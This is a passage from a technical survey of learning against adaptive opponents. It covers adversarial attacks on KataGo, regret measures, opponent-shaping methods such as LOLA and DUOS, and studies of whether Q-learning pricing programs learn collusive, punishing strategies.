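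*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested whether this had worked by training new adversaries against the updated program. The adversaries beat the strongest network from the end of 2023 and a stronger one from May 2024. One won 91% of its games against the 2023 network when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, that adversary averaged 0.82. No opponent could average more than about 0 against an equilibrium policy in an evenly balanced game.

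This adversary led KataGo to give away two stones again and again, rather than using the loops that the developers had trained against. The new attack worked less well than the old one when KataGo had more time to search. Still, after the developers changed the policy in response to one attack, attackers who could treat the new policy as fixed found another.

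## Learning against an opponent that adapts

KataGo's attackers could practise against a policy that did not change between games. Many opponents instead adjust to the learner, either because their policy responds to earlier moves or because they are learning too. To judge its results against such an opponent, the learner has to compare them with what would have happened if it had acted differently, which depends on how the opponent would have reacted.

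### External regret and policy regret

Regret is the gap between what a learner earned and what it would have earned by another course. The usual comparison is with the best single action, repeated in every round. Suppose a learner takes the actions a₁, …, a_T over T rounds. Its payoff in round t may depend on everything it has done so far, because the opponent may have reacted, so we can write it as uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ). Then:

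*External regret = max over a of Σ [uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)]*

*Policy regret = max over a of Σ [uₜ(a, …, a) − uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)]*

External regret changes the learner's moves but keeps the opponent's moves as observed. Policy regret replaces the learner's whole history and holds the opponent's policy fixed, so the opponent's moves can change in response. The two are equal if the opponent ignores what the learner does.

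They can differ greatly against tit-for-tat, a policy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's last move. The table shows 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs.

| Learner's policy | Earnings | Best constant action, opponent's moves fixed | External regret | Best constant action, opponent responds | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 102 | 102 | 0 | 200 | 98 |
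| Always cooperate | 200 | 300 | 100 | 200 | 0 |

Over 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, a learner that always defects gets 3 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 102. Its external regret is zero because defecting is the best reply to every move its opponent made. A learner that always cooperates earns 200, but its external regret is 100, since defecting against the same 100 cooperations would have earned 300. External regret therefore ranks the defector higher, even though tit-for-tat would not have kept cooperating with a learner that defected. Policy regret accounts for that reaction and ranks the cooperator higher.

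A learner cannot make both regrets small by mixing the two policies. Against tit-for-tat, each cooperation adds 1 to external regret. In every round but the last, it also subtracts 1 from policy regret, because it lowers the learner's payoff by 1 in that round and raises it by 2 in the next. The two regrets always add up to 98 or 100.

### Why the opponent's memory matters

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argued that external regret loses much of its meaning when the opponent adapts. External regret compares the learner's result with an impossible situation where the learner makes different moves but the opponent still reacts to the original ones. A learner could even earn very little and still have low external regret, by repeating an action that the opponent always punishes so severely that every possible next move looks equally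 bad.

A learner does well by either measure if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average per round shrinks towards zero. Arora and colleagues proved that no learner can guarantee this for policy regret against every opponent. Any learner has some action y that it chooses in the first round with probability p > 0. Suppose the opponent imposes a loss of 1 in every later round if the learner opened with y, and no loss otherwise. The learner's expected loss over T rounds is then about pT, although it would have lost nothing by choosing a different action throughout. Its external regret is zero, because its actions after the first round don't affect its losses.

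The proof relies on an opponent that never forgets the first move. If the opponent reacts only to the learner's last m actions, the learner can do much better by repeating each action for a block of rounds, long enough to include the opponent's reaction, and updating only on the block's average payoff. Tit-for-tat, for example, reacts only to the last action, so m is 1. A learner that looks at single rounds gets 3 or 1 from defecting and 2 or 0 from cooperating, depending on its previous move, so defection seems better by 1 in either case. In blocks of ten rounds, cooperation averages between 1.8 and 2 per round, and defection between 1 and 1.2.

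This technique works with any algorithm that has low external regret. If R(J) bounds the algorithm's external regret after J rounds, and each block has τ rounds, with τ greater than m and payoffs between 0 and 1, then

*Policy regret ≤ τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.*

The first term is the regret from choosing the wrong action for whole blocks. The second covers the first m rounds of each block, when the opponent is still reacting to the previous block, and the third covers any rounds left over at the end. Longer blocks reduce the second term but leave fewer chances to learn. For a fixed number of actions, the best block length gives policy regret that grows like T^(2/3), so a thousand times as many rounds cut the average regret per round by a factor of ten. Ofer Dekel and others showed in 2014 that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general if the learner sees only the payoff of the action it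 took.

### When both players are learning

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, proved that the conflict seen with tit-for-tat can be unavoidable. Against some opponents with short memories, any learner with low external regret has high policy regret, and vice versa. They also showed that both kinds of regret stay low if both players use learning algorithms that have low external regret and are stable, meaning that their choices would hardly have changed if the other player had moved differently in the last m rounds. Several standard algorithms meet these conditions.

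The two measures are compatible when the opponent is stable, because a stable opponent barely reacts to a change in the learner's last m moves. Policy regret in this result counts only that reaction. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two such learners end up defecting nearly all the time. Both have low regret by either measure, although each would earn twice as much if both cooperated.

If both players have low policy regret, their play approaches what Arora and colleagues call a policy equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each player has a rule for responding to the other's recent actions, and neither player would earn more by switching to a constant action once the other's rule had responded. For example, mutual cooperation is a policy equilibrium if both players use tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last action, because each would respond to constant defection by defecting.

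The corresponding concept for external regret is the coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over combinations of actions. In such an equilibrium, no player gains by switching to a single fixed action while the others keep playing as the distribution prescribes. The only one in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection. Arora and colleagues proved that every coarse correlated equilibrium can also arise from a policy equilibrium, but that some policy equilibria produce distributions that are not coarse correlated equilibria. Allowing for reactions therefore keeps the old equilibria and adds new ones, as it does for programs that read each other.

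### What later guarantees assume

In Markov games, where each move also changes the situation the players face next, limiting the opponent's memory is not enough to make learning efficient. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, considered an opponent that sees the learner's policy for each game and chooses its own in response to the learner's last m policies. If the opponent's response rule can change from one game to the next, the number of games needed for learning may grow exponentially with the length of each game. Even if the rule stays the same, the learner may have to try nearly every policy it has. With two actions, ten situations and five moves per game, it has 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, or about a quadrillion.

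An opponent with an arbitrary reaction rule can respond in completely different ways to two almost identical policies, so a learner that tries one learns nothing about the response to the other. Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore also require the opponent to respond similarly to similar policies. With this requirement, policy regret grows only as the square root of the number of games.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends this to games in which the players see only part of the situation. The opponent follows a fixed reaction rule (also Arora's term), and its response must vary smoothly with how the learner's policies would look given what the opponent can observe. The learner's own observations over a few moves must also be enough to distinguish different hidden situations. The algorithm keeps one policy for a series of games so that the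 opponent's response can settle, but ends the series early if the data contradict its model of the game. Policy regret again grows like a square root, ignoring logarithmic factors. No algorithm can beat this rate even against an opponent that never reacts, so under these assumptions the opponent's reactions do not slow the rate of learning.

All the measures so far compare the learner with a constant action or a single fixed policy. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) defines repeated policy regret, which also allows comparison with policies that respond to the history and change over time. If two tit-for-tat players play each other for 100 rounds, each has an external regret of 100. Each player's repeated policy regret is at most 1, because the only way to do better is to defect in the last round.

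They prove that no learner can keep this regret low unless the alternative policies change slowly and both those policies and the opponents have imperfect recall. A short memory is not enough, because players can carry information forward in their own actions. For example, an opponent that cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round will never cooperate again after a single defection, because each of its own defections triggers the next.

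Liu and colleagues therefore require the influence of the past to fade. If two histories have the same last L rounds, the probability of any action after one must be at least 1 − γ^(L+1) times its probability after the other, for some γ below 1. When L is zero, this applies to any two histories, so it excludes exact tit-for-tat, which cooperates with certainty after some histories and never after others. A slightly random version can qualify if γ is close to 1.

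One of their efficient algorithms requires γ to be at most 1/8 in a two-player game, and it controls only a weaker form of regret, which considers changing the learner's policy in just one round at a time. With γ that small, the learner's last move can raise the opponent's chance of cooperating only from about 47% to about 53%. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating would lower the learner's payoff by 1 and raise its expected payoff in the next round by about 0.13, so the learner could safely ignore the reaction. Another of their algorithms allows stronger reactions, but only if opponents change their policies slowly, have a bounded memory and always give every action some minimum probability. With that algorithm, halving the average regret may take 16 times as many rounds.

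*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) allows the opponent unlimited memory but limits the total size of its reactions over T rounds to the order of √T, so the average reaction per round must shrink towards zero as T grows. This limit can exclude an opponent that penalizes the learner for every change of action, even though such an opponent needs to remember only one round.

| What the opponent may do | Growth of regret over T rounds or games | Source |
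|---|---|---|
| React to anything in the past | T | Arora and colleagues, 2012 |
| React to the last m actions | T^(2/3) | Arora and colleagues, 2012 |
| Learn with a stable algorithm | T^(1/2) | Arora and colleagues, 2018 |
| React to the last m policies by a fixed rule, and similarly to similar policies | T^(1/2) | Nguyen-Tang and Arora; Arora |
| React with a bounded memory and some randomness, while changing its policy slowly | T^(3/4), if the total change stays bounded | Liu and colleagues |

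The rates are not directly comparable, because the studies compare the learner with different alternatives. But every rate below T depends on a restriction on how the opponent may react, and the guarantee no longer holds if a real opponent violates that restriction. The learner may not detect the violation, because it never sees how the opponent would have responded to other courses of action.

### Learning to influence another learner

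If the opponent is also learning, a learner can try to influence what the opponent learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known method, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be the agents' expected payoffs. An ordinary learner, which this literature calls naive, changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁ fastest while θ₂ stays the same. LOLA instead assumes that the other agent is about to take a naive learning step of size η, and takes into account how θ₁ affects that step:

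*θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ [∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂]*

Here δ is agent 1's step size, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are derivatives with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. A naive learner uses only the first term in the brackets. The second term is how much agent 1 would gain from a change in the other agent's policy, multiplied by how much agent 1 can affect the direction of that change.

For example, suppose that in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agent 2 cooperates with probability c in every round. Agent 1 cooperates with probability k if agent 2 cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects. The average payoffs are V₁ = 2c + 1 − kc and V₂ = 2kc + 1 − c. With c fixed, raising k lowers V₁, so the naive term is −c and a naive learner lowers k towards zero. Agent 2 then learns to defect. The extra term is η × (2 − k) × 2, which is positive because a higher k makes agent 2 learn to cooperate more. If c and k are both 1/2,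 the two terms add up to −1/2 + 3η, so a LOLA agent raises k if η is above 1/6.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with policies that respond to the previous round. Adding 3 to their payoffs gives the ones used here. Two naive learners ended up with an average of 1.02 per round, close to mutual defection. Two LOLA agents averaged 1.94 and played in a way consistent with tit-for-tat about 81% of the time. In a further experiment, they paired different learning rules:

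| | Other agent is naive | Other agent uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive agent's payoff** | 1.01 | 1.46 |
| **LOLA agent's payoff** | 1.72 | 1.96 |
| **Second-order LOLA agent's payoff** | 1.54 | 1.83 |

The second-order version of LOLA assumes that the other agent uses LOLA. If two designers each choose one of these learning rules, both choosing LOLA is a Nash equilibrium. This result applies the fixed-others rule to learning rules instead of policies, so the other agent's learning rule stays fixed while its policy changes. Foerster and colleagues left open whether an agent that searched more widely for a policy could exploit LOLA.

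### When the other agent is doing the same

A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is a naive learner, so it mispredicts another LOLA agent. In their work on embedded agents, Meulemans and colleagues criticise learning-aware methods more generally because these methods often implicitly assume that other agents are not learning-aware. Stackelberg's two leaders made the same kind of mistake when each expected the other to follow.

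*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces LOLA's learning failures to agents that act on the mistaken assumption that their opponent will comply. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" and looks for learning rules that are consistent with each other, much as Bresnahan required firms' conjectures to match their rivals' actual reactions.

Even so, two LOLA agents often cooperate. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation. Against a naive learner, the policy with the highest payoff is extortion. The agent responds so that the other gains by cooperating, but keeps most of the benefit for itself, as in Nisan's 51% rule. When two extortionate agents meet, each gives the other a reason to cooperate more, and further learning turns extortion into mutual cooperation.

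LOLA agents follow this path only if they look just a few learning steps ahead. A LOLA agent models the other agent as a naive learner that starts from the other's actual policy. After a few predicted steps, this modeled learner still resembles the real agent, which is hard to extort, but after many steps it becomes easy to extort. When Meulemans and colleagues increased the number of steps, both agents kept trying to extort each other and received low payoffs, because each wrongly modeled the other as a naive learner.

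Their own method, COALA-PG, does not need access to the other agent's policy or learning rule. The agent observes many games in a row and learns how its actions in one game affect the other's behaviour in later ones. This is an ordinary learning problem as long as the other agents' learning rules stay the same. When trained in a group that included naive learners, COALA-PG agents extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other. Without naive learners, they defected because they could not observe others learning and so had no evidence that their actions could influence how others learned.

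In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed the division into naive and learning-aware agents. They object that existing methods assume how other agents learn, and that these assumptions are often inconsistent. Their agents played half their 100-round games against other learning agents and half against randomly chosen fixed policies, without being told which kind they faced. The agents therefore learned to infer and adapt to an opponent's policy during a game. This made them open to extortion by other agents learning across games, and as the agents pressured each other, they again came to cooperate. When the researchers revealed each opponent's identity or removed the fixed policies, the agents ended up defecting.

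*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes an agent that tries to influence its opponent's beliefs instead of the opponent's policy. This can improve behaviour in controlled games where the players' interests partly conflict, but in games with hidden roles the results depend heavily on how well the agent estimates future rewards.

### An update rule found by training

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) goes further and trains the learning rule itself. In its method, DUOS, a neural network takes the agent's own experience after each match and computes how to change the agent's policy. The network has no access to the opponent's policy, learning rule or payoffs. The basic version did 40% of its training against copies of itself, 40% against naive learners and 20% against opponents that nearly always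 chose the same action. The researchers then added opponents trained to exploit DUOS.

When DUOS played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a naive learner, both agents at first cooperated in about half the rounds. After 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. Against a copy of itself, DUOS reached 99.8% mutual cooperation.

Lee and colleagues also replayed the matches with DUOS frozen at its final policy from the start. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. Its cooperation had depended on how DUOS's policy changed during the original matches, so testing only the final policy would not have shown DUOS's main effect on the other agent.

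DUOS had the best average score in a tournament of five games. It came first in the Prisoner's Dilemma despite scoring less than its opponent in six of eight pairings, because the ranking counted total reward rather than margin of victory. It came third of five in a grid game about collecting coins, where its rule was almost the same as an ordinary naive one.

An agent's training opponents determine which reactions it is prepared for, much as the restrictions in the theorems do. In Chicken, two earlier shaping methods, M-FOS and SHAPER, went straight against DUOS, which did not yield, so most of their encounters ended in crashes. Lee and colleagues suggest that M-FOS and SHAPER went straight because they had trained only against naive learners, which can be taught to swerve.

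## Pricing algorithms that keep prices high

Many firms let software set their prices, and some of these programs learn by trial and error. Competition authorities worry that such programs could learn to keep prices high even if nobody told them to. In a repeated game, high prices can be an equilibrium if every firm would respond to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price. Economists have therefore studied how trained pricing programs react when a rival deviates.

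*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment. Two simulated firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. In each period, both firms choose one of 15 prices at the same time. When a firm raises its price, some of its buyers switch to its rival and others stop buying. If the firms met only once, the Nash equilibrium price would be about 1.47, and each would earn a profit of about 0.22. A monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.93 and earn about 0.34 on each.

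### How the programs learn

Each firm's program uses Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price. A situation is the pair of prices that the two firms charged in the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 3,375 entries. The entry Q(s, p) estimates the total discounted profit from charging p in situation s and choosing the best prices afterwards. After each period, the program updates the one entry it has just used:

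*Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ max over p′ of Q(s′, p′)]*

Here π is the profit it has just earned, s′ is the new situation, δ is the discount factor (0.95) and α is the learning rate (0.15 in the main experiment).

For example, suppose the entry for undercutting the rival is 6.40. The program undercuts and earns 0.35, but the best entry in the new situation is only 6.00, because low prices have usually followed an undercut. The term in brackets is 0.35 + 0.95 × 6.00 = 6.05, so the entry for undercutting falls to about 6.35. A program can thus learn that undercutting does not pay, without any model of its rival.

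The programs choose all their prices at random at first, about 67% of them after 100,000 periods, and less than 2% after a million. A session ends once the best price in every situation has stayed the same for 100,000 periods. The programs cannot communicate, and they start with no information about demand.

Over 1,000 sessions, the firms' average profit ended up 85% of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level.

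### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues then tested how the trained programs respond to a deviation. They forced one program to cut its price for one period, to the level that would maximize its profit in that period if the rival's price stayed the same. Afterwards, both programs followed their learned policies again.

In a common case, both firms had settled on a price of 1.78. After one firm was forced to cut its price, its rival lowered its own by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, and the two prices usually climbed back within five to seven periods. The cut reduced the deviator's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Cuts of other sizes gave similar results.

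Economists usually reserve the word collusion for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing deviations. Calvano and colleagues concluded that their programs had learned to do this, for several reasons besides the forced cut:

- Programs that could not observe past prices, and so could not punish, priced close to the competitive level. Programs that put little weight on future profits also earned much less.
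- After a small forced cut, both prices fell further in the next period, below the price the deviator had just charged. A system that simply drifted back to its resting point would be unlikely to do this.
- Across different settings for learning and exploration, the harsher the rival's response, the higher the profits (a correlation of 0.76).

### One market under five assumptions about the rival

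Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and then examined the trained pairs with learning switched off. Their collusion index measures prices instead of profits, with 0 for the Nash price and 1 for the monopoly price. The pairs averaged 0.67. This is consistent with the 85% that Calvano and colleagues reported for profits, because profits change little near the monopoly price. Two firms that charge 1.78 are 68% of the way to the monopoly price but earn about 87% of the extra profit.

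How an analyst judges a deviation depends on how they assume the rival will react. The last row of the table comes from Calvano and colleagues, and the other rows come from the audit.

| Assumption about the rival | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Its price stays fixed during the period of the cut | Profit from a one-period cut, in that period | +0.035 |
| It responds with its frozen policy | Discounted profit from the same cut, over all periods | −0.173 |
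| It responds with its frozen policy | Discounted profit from the best possible plan | +17.5% |
| It is an unfamiliar program with a frozen policy | Collusion index | Falls from 0.669 to 0.134 |
| It is an unfamiliar program that keeps learning | Share of the extra profit | Falls from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovers |

Both firms set their prices at the same time, so the rival cannot respond until the period after the cut. In the period of the cut, the deviator gains 0.035 on a profit of about 0.32. The rival then reacts according to its policy, and the deviator loses 0.208 over the later periods, after discounting. The net loss of 0.173 is about 3% of the deviator's total discounted profit, close to the figure that Calvano and colleagues found. The cut was unprofitable in 946 of the 1,024 pairs, or 92%.

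This calculation holds the rival's policy fixed, as Nash equilibrium requires, but it also assumes that the deviator returns to its learned policy after the price cut. That policy may be a poor choice in the new situation. A test for Nash equilibrium has to consider every other plan the deviator could follow.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the best plan exactly. Let f(s) be the price that the rival's frozen policy sets in situation s. If the deviator charges p, the next situation is the pair (p, f(s)). The highest discounted profit available from situation s, written V(s), therefore satisfies

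*V(s) = max over p of [π(p, f(s)) + δ V(p, f(s))].*

Each of the 225 situations has one such equation, and a computer can solve them together. On average, the best plan raised a program's discounted profit by 17.5%, and the largest gain was 93.7%. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already playing a best response to their partner, and both programs did so in only one pair.

A deviator whose rival never reacted would gain less than this, earning an extra 0.035 per period on a profit of about 0.32, or roughly 11%. The best plans therefore probably work by steering the rival towards prices that suit the deviator, using the same reactions that make a naive price cut unprofitable.

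An invented example shows how a single price cut can lose money even when a longer plan is profitable. Suppose a firm earns 10 per period if both prices are high, 7 if both are low, 14 if only its own price is low, and 2 if only its rival's price is low. The rival charges the high price if the two prices matched in the previous period, and the low price otherwise. The firm's learned policy returns to the high price immediately after a cut.

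| What the firm does | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its price high | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Cuts once, then follows its learned policy | 14 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 33 |
| Keeps its price low | 14 | 7 | 14 | 7 | 42 |

The rival in this example repeats a price that earned at least 10 and otherwise switches. Game theorists call this policy win-stay, lose-shift, and *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful Q-learning programs in a simplified market learned it. A single price cut fails against this rival because the firm raises its price again just as the rival lowers its own. A firm that keeps its price low avoids this and undercuts the rival every second period.

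### Whether the response is a punishment

The audit also tested whether the drop and recovery in prices was good evidence of punishment. In one control, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced a program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. The rival still cut its price, to about 1.51, in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, and both prices then returned to their previous levels.

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already found that price rises, like price cuts, set off price wars. They also found that programs may settle on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and punish deviations from those. A human cartel would have no reason to punish a member for charging more. They accept, however, that such behaviour can be part of an equilibrium, since programs may follow a policy of punishing every departure from the expected price. The result suggests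 that the programs are less like a human cartel, but it doesn't show that price cuts would be profitable.

A second control concerned the return to high prices. Two frozen policies turn each pair of prices into a definite next pair, and with only 225 pairs, play must eventually repeat. In 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs of programs, play reached the same price or cycle from every possible starting point. Prices would therefore have returned after any disturbance. For comparison, the researchers filled tables with random numbers and ran the same test:

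| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in which prices returned exactly | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average time to return, in periods | 5.1 | 14.1 |

Training made the return faster and more reliable, but even random policies usually produced one. A return to high prices is therefore weak evidence of punishment, though it isn't evidence against it, because any temporary punishment ends this way. The players in Taylor's dial game, whose threat is credible, also go back to 99 degrees from any starting point. Calvano and colleagues had reported that play returned to the long-run prices from every starting point in 92% of sessions.

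Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also wrote two punishing policies by hand to check that a table of this size could hold one. The first charged a low price for as long as its rival did, and the second kept punishing its rival indefinitely after a price cut. Both worked as intended, so the programs' short memory does not explain why an audit would find no punishing policy.

Finally, they matched each trained program with a scripted opponent that charged a cooperative price until the program undercut it, then charged the Nash price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut this opponent. This counts against the idea that the programs have a general understanding of punishment. But every test started from the same cooperative price, which was not necessarily the price a program had settled on with its partner, so many programs were in situations they had rarely encountered late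 in training.

### Trained programs with new partners

The programs do not seem to have learned a general policy for sustaining high prices, because they cooperated much less when paired with programs from different training runs. In 2,000 random matchings with learning switched off, the average collusion index was 0.134, about 80% lower than with the original partners. It was about the same (0.138) when both programs had settled on the same price in training. Cooperation failed because neither program's reactions fitted the other's.

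According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Eschenbaum and others had found the same collapse in a market with 20 prices and attributed it to overfitting, meaning that each program had adapted too closely to the one partner it trained with. When they let each program observe only its own last price, high prices survived the change of partner. Such a program cannot react directly to a rival's undercut, so the survival of high prices in this case is not a sign of punishment.

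When Calvano and colleagues re-matched their programs, they left learning on and switched off only the random exploration. The firms' share of the extra profit fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose again as the programs adapted to each other. The new pairs stabilized in less than a tenth of the original training time, though with somewhat lower profits. Switching learning off shows how a program behaves with a new partner before either adapts, but not how quickly the pair can rebuild high prices, which also matters if a firm in a real market replaces its software.

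### The case for the original reading

The strongest evidence for the original interpretation is that about half of the sessions in the main experiment ended in what Calvano and colleagues classified as a Nash equilibrium. On average, the programs gave up only 0.2% of their potential profit by not playing a best response. Calvano and colleagues concluded that even a very clever opponent could do little to exploit the trained programs.

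That is hard to reconcile with an average gain of 17.5%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the two studies measured different things. As they read the earlier paper, its figure is the gain from changing one price and then following the learned policy, checked only in situations that arise in normal play. The earlier paper describes a comparison with best responses, but it also mentions solving a system of linear equations, which works when the later policy is given but not when the best later policy has to be found at the same time.

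In the dial game, checking single-round deviations was enough to establish an equilibrium because the check covered every possible history. A check that covers only normal play can miss a profitable plan that leaves the usual path and keeps deviating. Calvano and colleagues found that their programs very rarely played a subgame perfect equilibrium, so their policies left room for profitable changes off that path.

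Differences in training explain part of the gap. In the audit, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained their main pairs for a fixed two million periods and restarted them from random prices every 10,000. They therefore trained five more pairs without restarts, using Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule. The one-period price cut was unprofitable in all five pairs, but the best plan still gained 10.4% on average. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests more complete training reduces the gain without removing it.

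The audit covers one market and one learning method, and its main results use one set of 15 prices. When the researchers divided the same range into 200 prices without training for longer, the collusion index fell to 0.23. Calvano and colleagues also found less collusion with more closely spaced prices, but their firms still earned 70% of the extra profit with 100 prices.

Other experiments have found responses that look more like punishment. In Ye (2025), *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Q-learning programs observed whether demand was high or low before setting prices. When they put enough weight on the future, every undercut lost money on average, even in periods of high demand, when the immediate gain from undercutting is largest. After a cut, prices often stayed at the competitive level for some time and then jumped back instead of climbing gradually. In *Autonomous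 algorithmic collusion*, firms took turns setting prices, and Q-learning programs converged to collusive equilibria if they had few prices to choose from.

Banerjee (2026), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, trained neural networks in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. The networks cut their prices when a rival did and followed a rival's price rises, as a human cartel would. This may partly reflect the design, because each network received a summary of whether its rival had recently cut, held or raised its price, and chose from moves such as matching or undercutting the rival.

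Banerjee then added an "order book", which collected advance commitments from buyers and gave them to any seller that cut its price far enough. That seller kept some sales even if its rival retaliated. Networks trained in this market charged 6.2% more than the Nash price, compared with 11.8% without the order book. A forced price cut, which had been unprofitable without the order book, became profitable. This suggests that the rival's response had been helping to keep prices high, although guaranteed sales also make a price cut more attractive regardless of how the rival responds.

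### Prices that stay high because nobody tries a cut

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso propose a different explanation for the high prices. As exploration fades, the programs visit fewer situations. They keep updating the entries for their usual prices, while the other entries retain old values from when the rival behaved differently. The programs can miss a profitable deviation because neither tries it any more.

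Chica, Guo and Lerman proved in *Learning to Charge More* (2026) that this can happen. Suppose every entry in both tables starts at zero, and both programs happen to charge the same high price throughout the exploration phase. Each period's profit raises the entry for that price, while the entries for all other prices stay at zero. Once exploration ends, both programs choose the high price forever. Undercutting would earn more, but neither program tries it, so its entry stays at zero.

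The proof's lower bound on the probability of such lock-in is very small, at most 1 in 50,625 with two firms and 15 prices, because the argument counts just one of many possible price sequences. The theorem therefore shows that lock-in can happen, but not that it is common. The same argument applies to the competitive price, so chance during exploration can decide which price the firms end up charging.

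Lock-in of this kind resembles a self-confirming equilibrium, a concept Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced in 1993. In such an equilibrium, each player does what is best given its beliefs, and its beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens. They may be wrong about what would happen after a deviation, as with the embedded agents that never tested whether a defection would bring retaliation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso offer this as an unproven interpretation of their trained pairs. The interpretation fits pairs whose policies are far from a best response better than pairs in which a price cut really would lose money.

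Chica and colleagues also show that Q-learning can arrive at trigger strategies when its table has the right values, and that these strategies can form a subgame perfect equilibrium. High prices in different sessions may therefore have different causes and, as in the dial game, an observer could not tell from the prices alone whether a deviation would be profitable.

### Learning about prices that a firm did not charge

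If pricing programs keep prices high because they have never learned the value of a cut, programs that also learn about prices they did not charge should behave differently. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes tested this in 2022 by comparing ordinary Q-learning, which they call asynchronous, with a synchronous version that updates its value estimates for all prices in every period. Chica and colleagues report that the asynchronous programs could sustain prices close to the monopoly level in a simple market, while the synchronous ones priced competitively.

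The synchronous update needs an estimate of what each other price would have earned. For a program that cares only about the current period, it is

*Q(p) ← (1 − α) Q(p) + α π(p, b) for every price p,*

where b is the price that the rival actually charged. Suppose that both firms charge 1.78 in the market described earlier, and each earns about 0.32. With the rival's price held at 1.78, a price of 1.62 would have earned about 0.35. The program raises the entry for 1.62 accordingly, and before long it undercuts. Its rival does the same, and prices fall until neither firm's records show that another price would have earned more. This is the Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game.

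Here the fixed-others rule is part of the learning algorithm. Like external regret, π(p, b) changes the firm's own price while holding the rival's fixed. This is correct within a single period, because the rival has already chosen its price. It omits the rival's later responses, but these don't matter to a program for which only the current period counts. The result of Asker and his co-authors therefore explains high prices among short-sighted programs, which punishment would not deter. It does not settle whether patient programs would compete or collude, because they would also need to know how each price affects later periods.

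The update also requires some knowledge of demand, since the firm has to estimate sales at prices it did not charge. Frick (2026) points out in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that ordinary Q-learning needs no such economic model.

Many simpler algorithms reach competitive prices even though they observe only the profit from the price they charged. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) studies programs that keep no record of the rival's prices and so cannot punish a price cut. The paper proves that one large class of these programs ends up at or next to the Nash price in several standard markets. Programs in this class almost never choose a price whose average past profit is clearly lower than another's.

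The main exception in Bichler and colleagues' experiments was UCB, an algorithm that favours prices it has tried only a few times. Prices stayed high when all the sellers used identical copies of it. Bichler and colleagues cite Hansen and others, who found that such copies come to explore prices in a correlated way. Each copy then learns mostly what happens when the sellers' prices move together, which makes high prices look better than they would if only one seller changed its price. When Bichler and colleagues combined different algorithms in the same market, prices soon fell to the Nash level.

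### Faster learning

Q-learning is too slow to explain collusion in many real markets. If firms changed their prices every hour, a million periods would take more than a century. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, argues that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria only over timescales too long to matter to a firm.

Frick used a newer method, soft actor-critic, in which neural networks choose from a continuous range of prices. Learning about one price also changes the program's estimates for similar prices. After 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly prices, the firms earned roughly 30% of the extra profit on average over 100 runs.

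Frick then froze the policies and forced one-period price cuts. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of tests, and in most of the others it gained the deviator at most a few hundredths of a percent over the next 100 periods. Of the unprofitable cuts, 83% remained unprofitable when the deviator repeated them for five periods. Neither test involved a search for the most profitable deviation, so the policies may be easier to exploit than these figures suggest.

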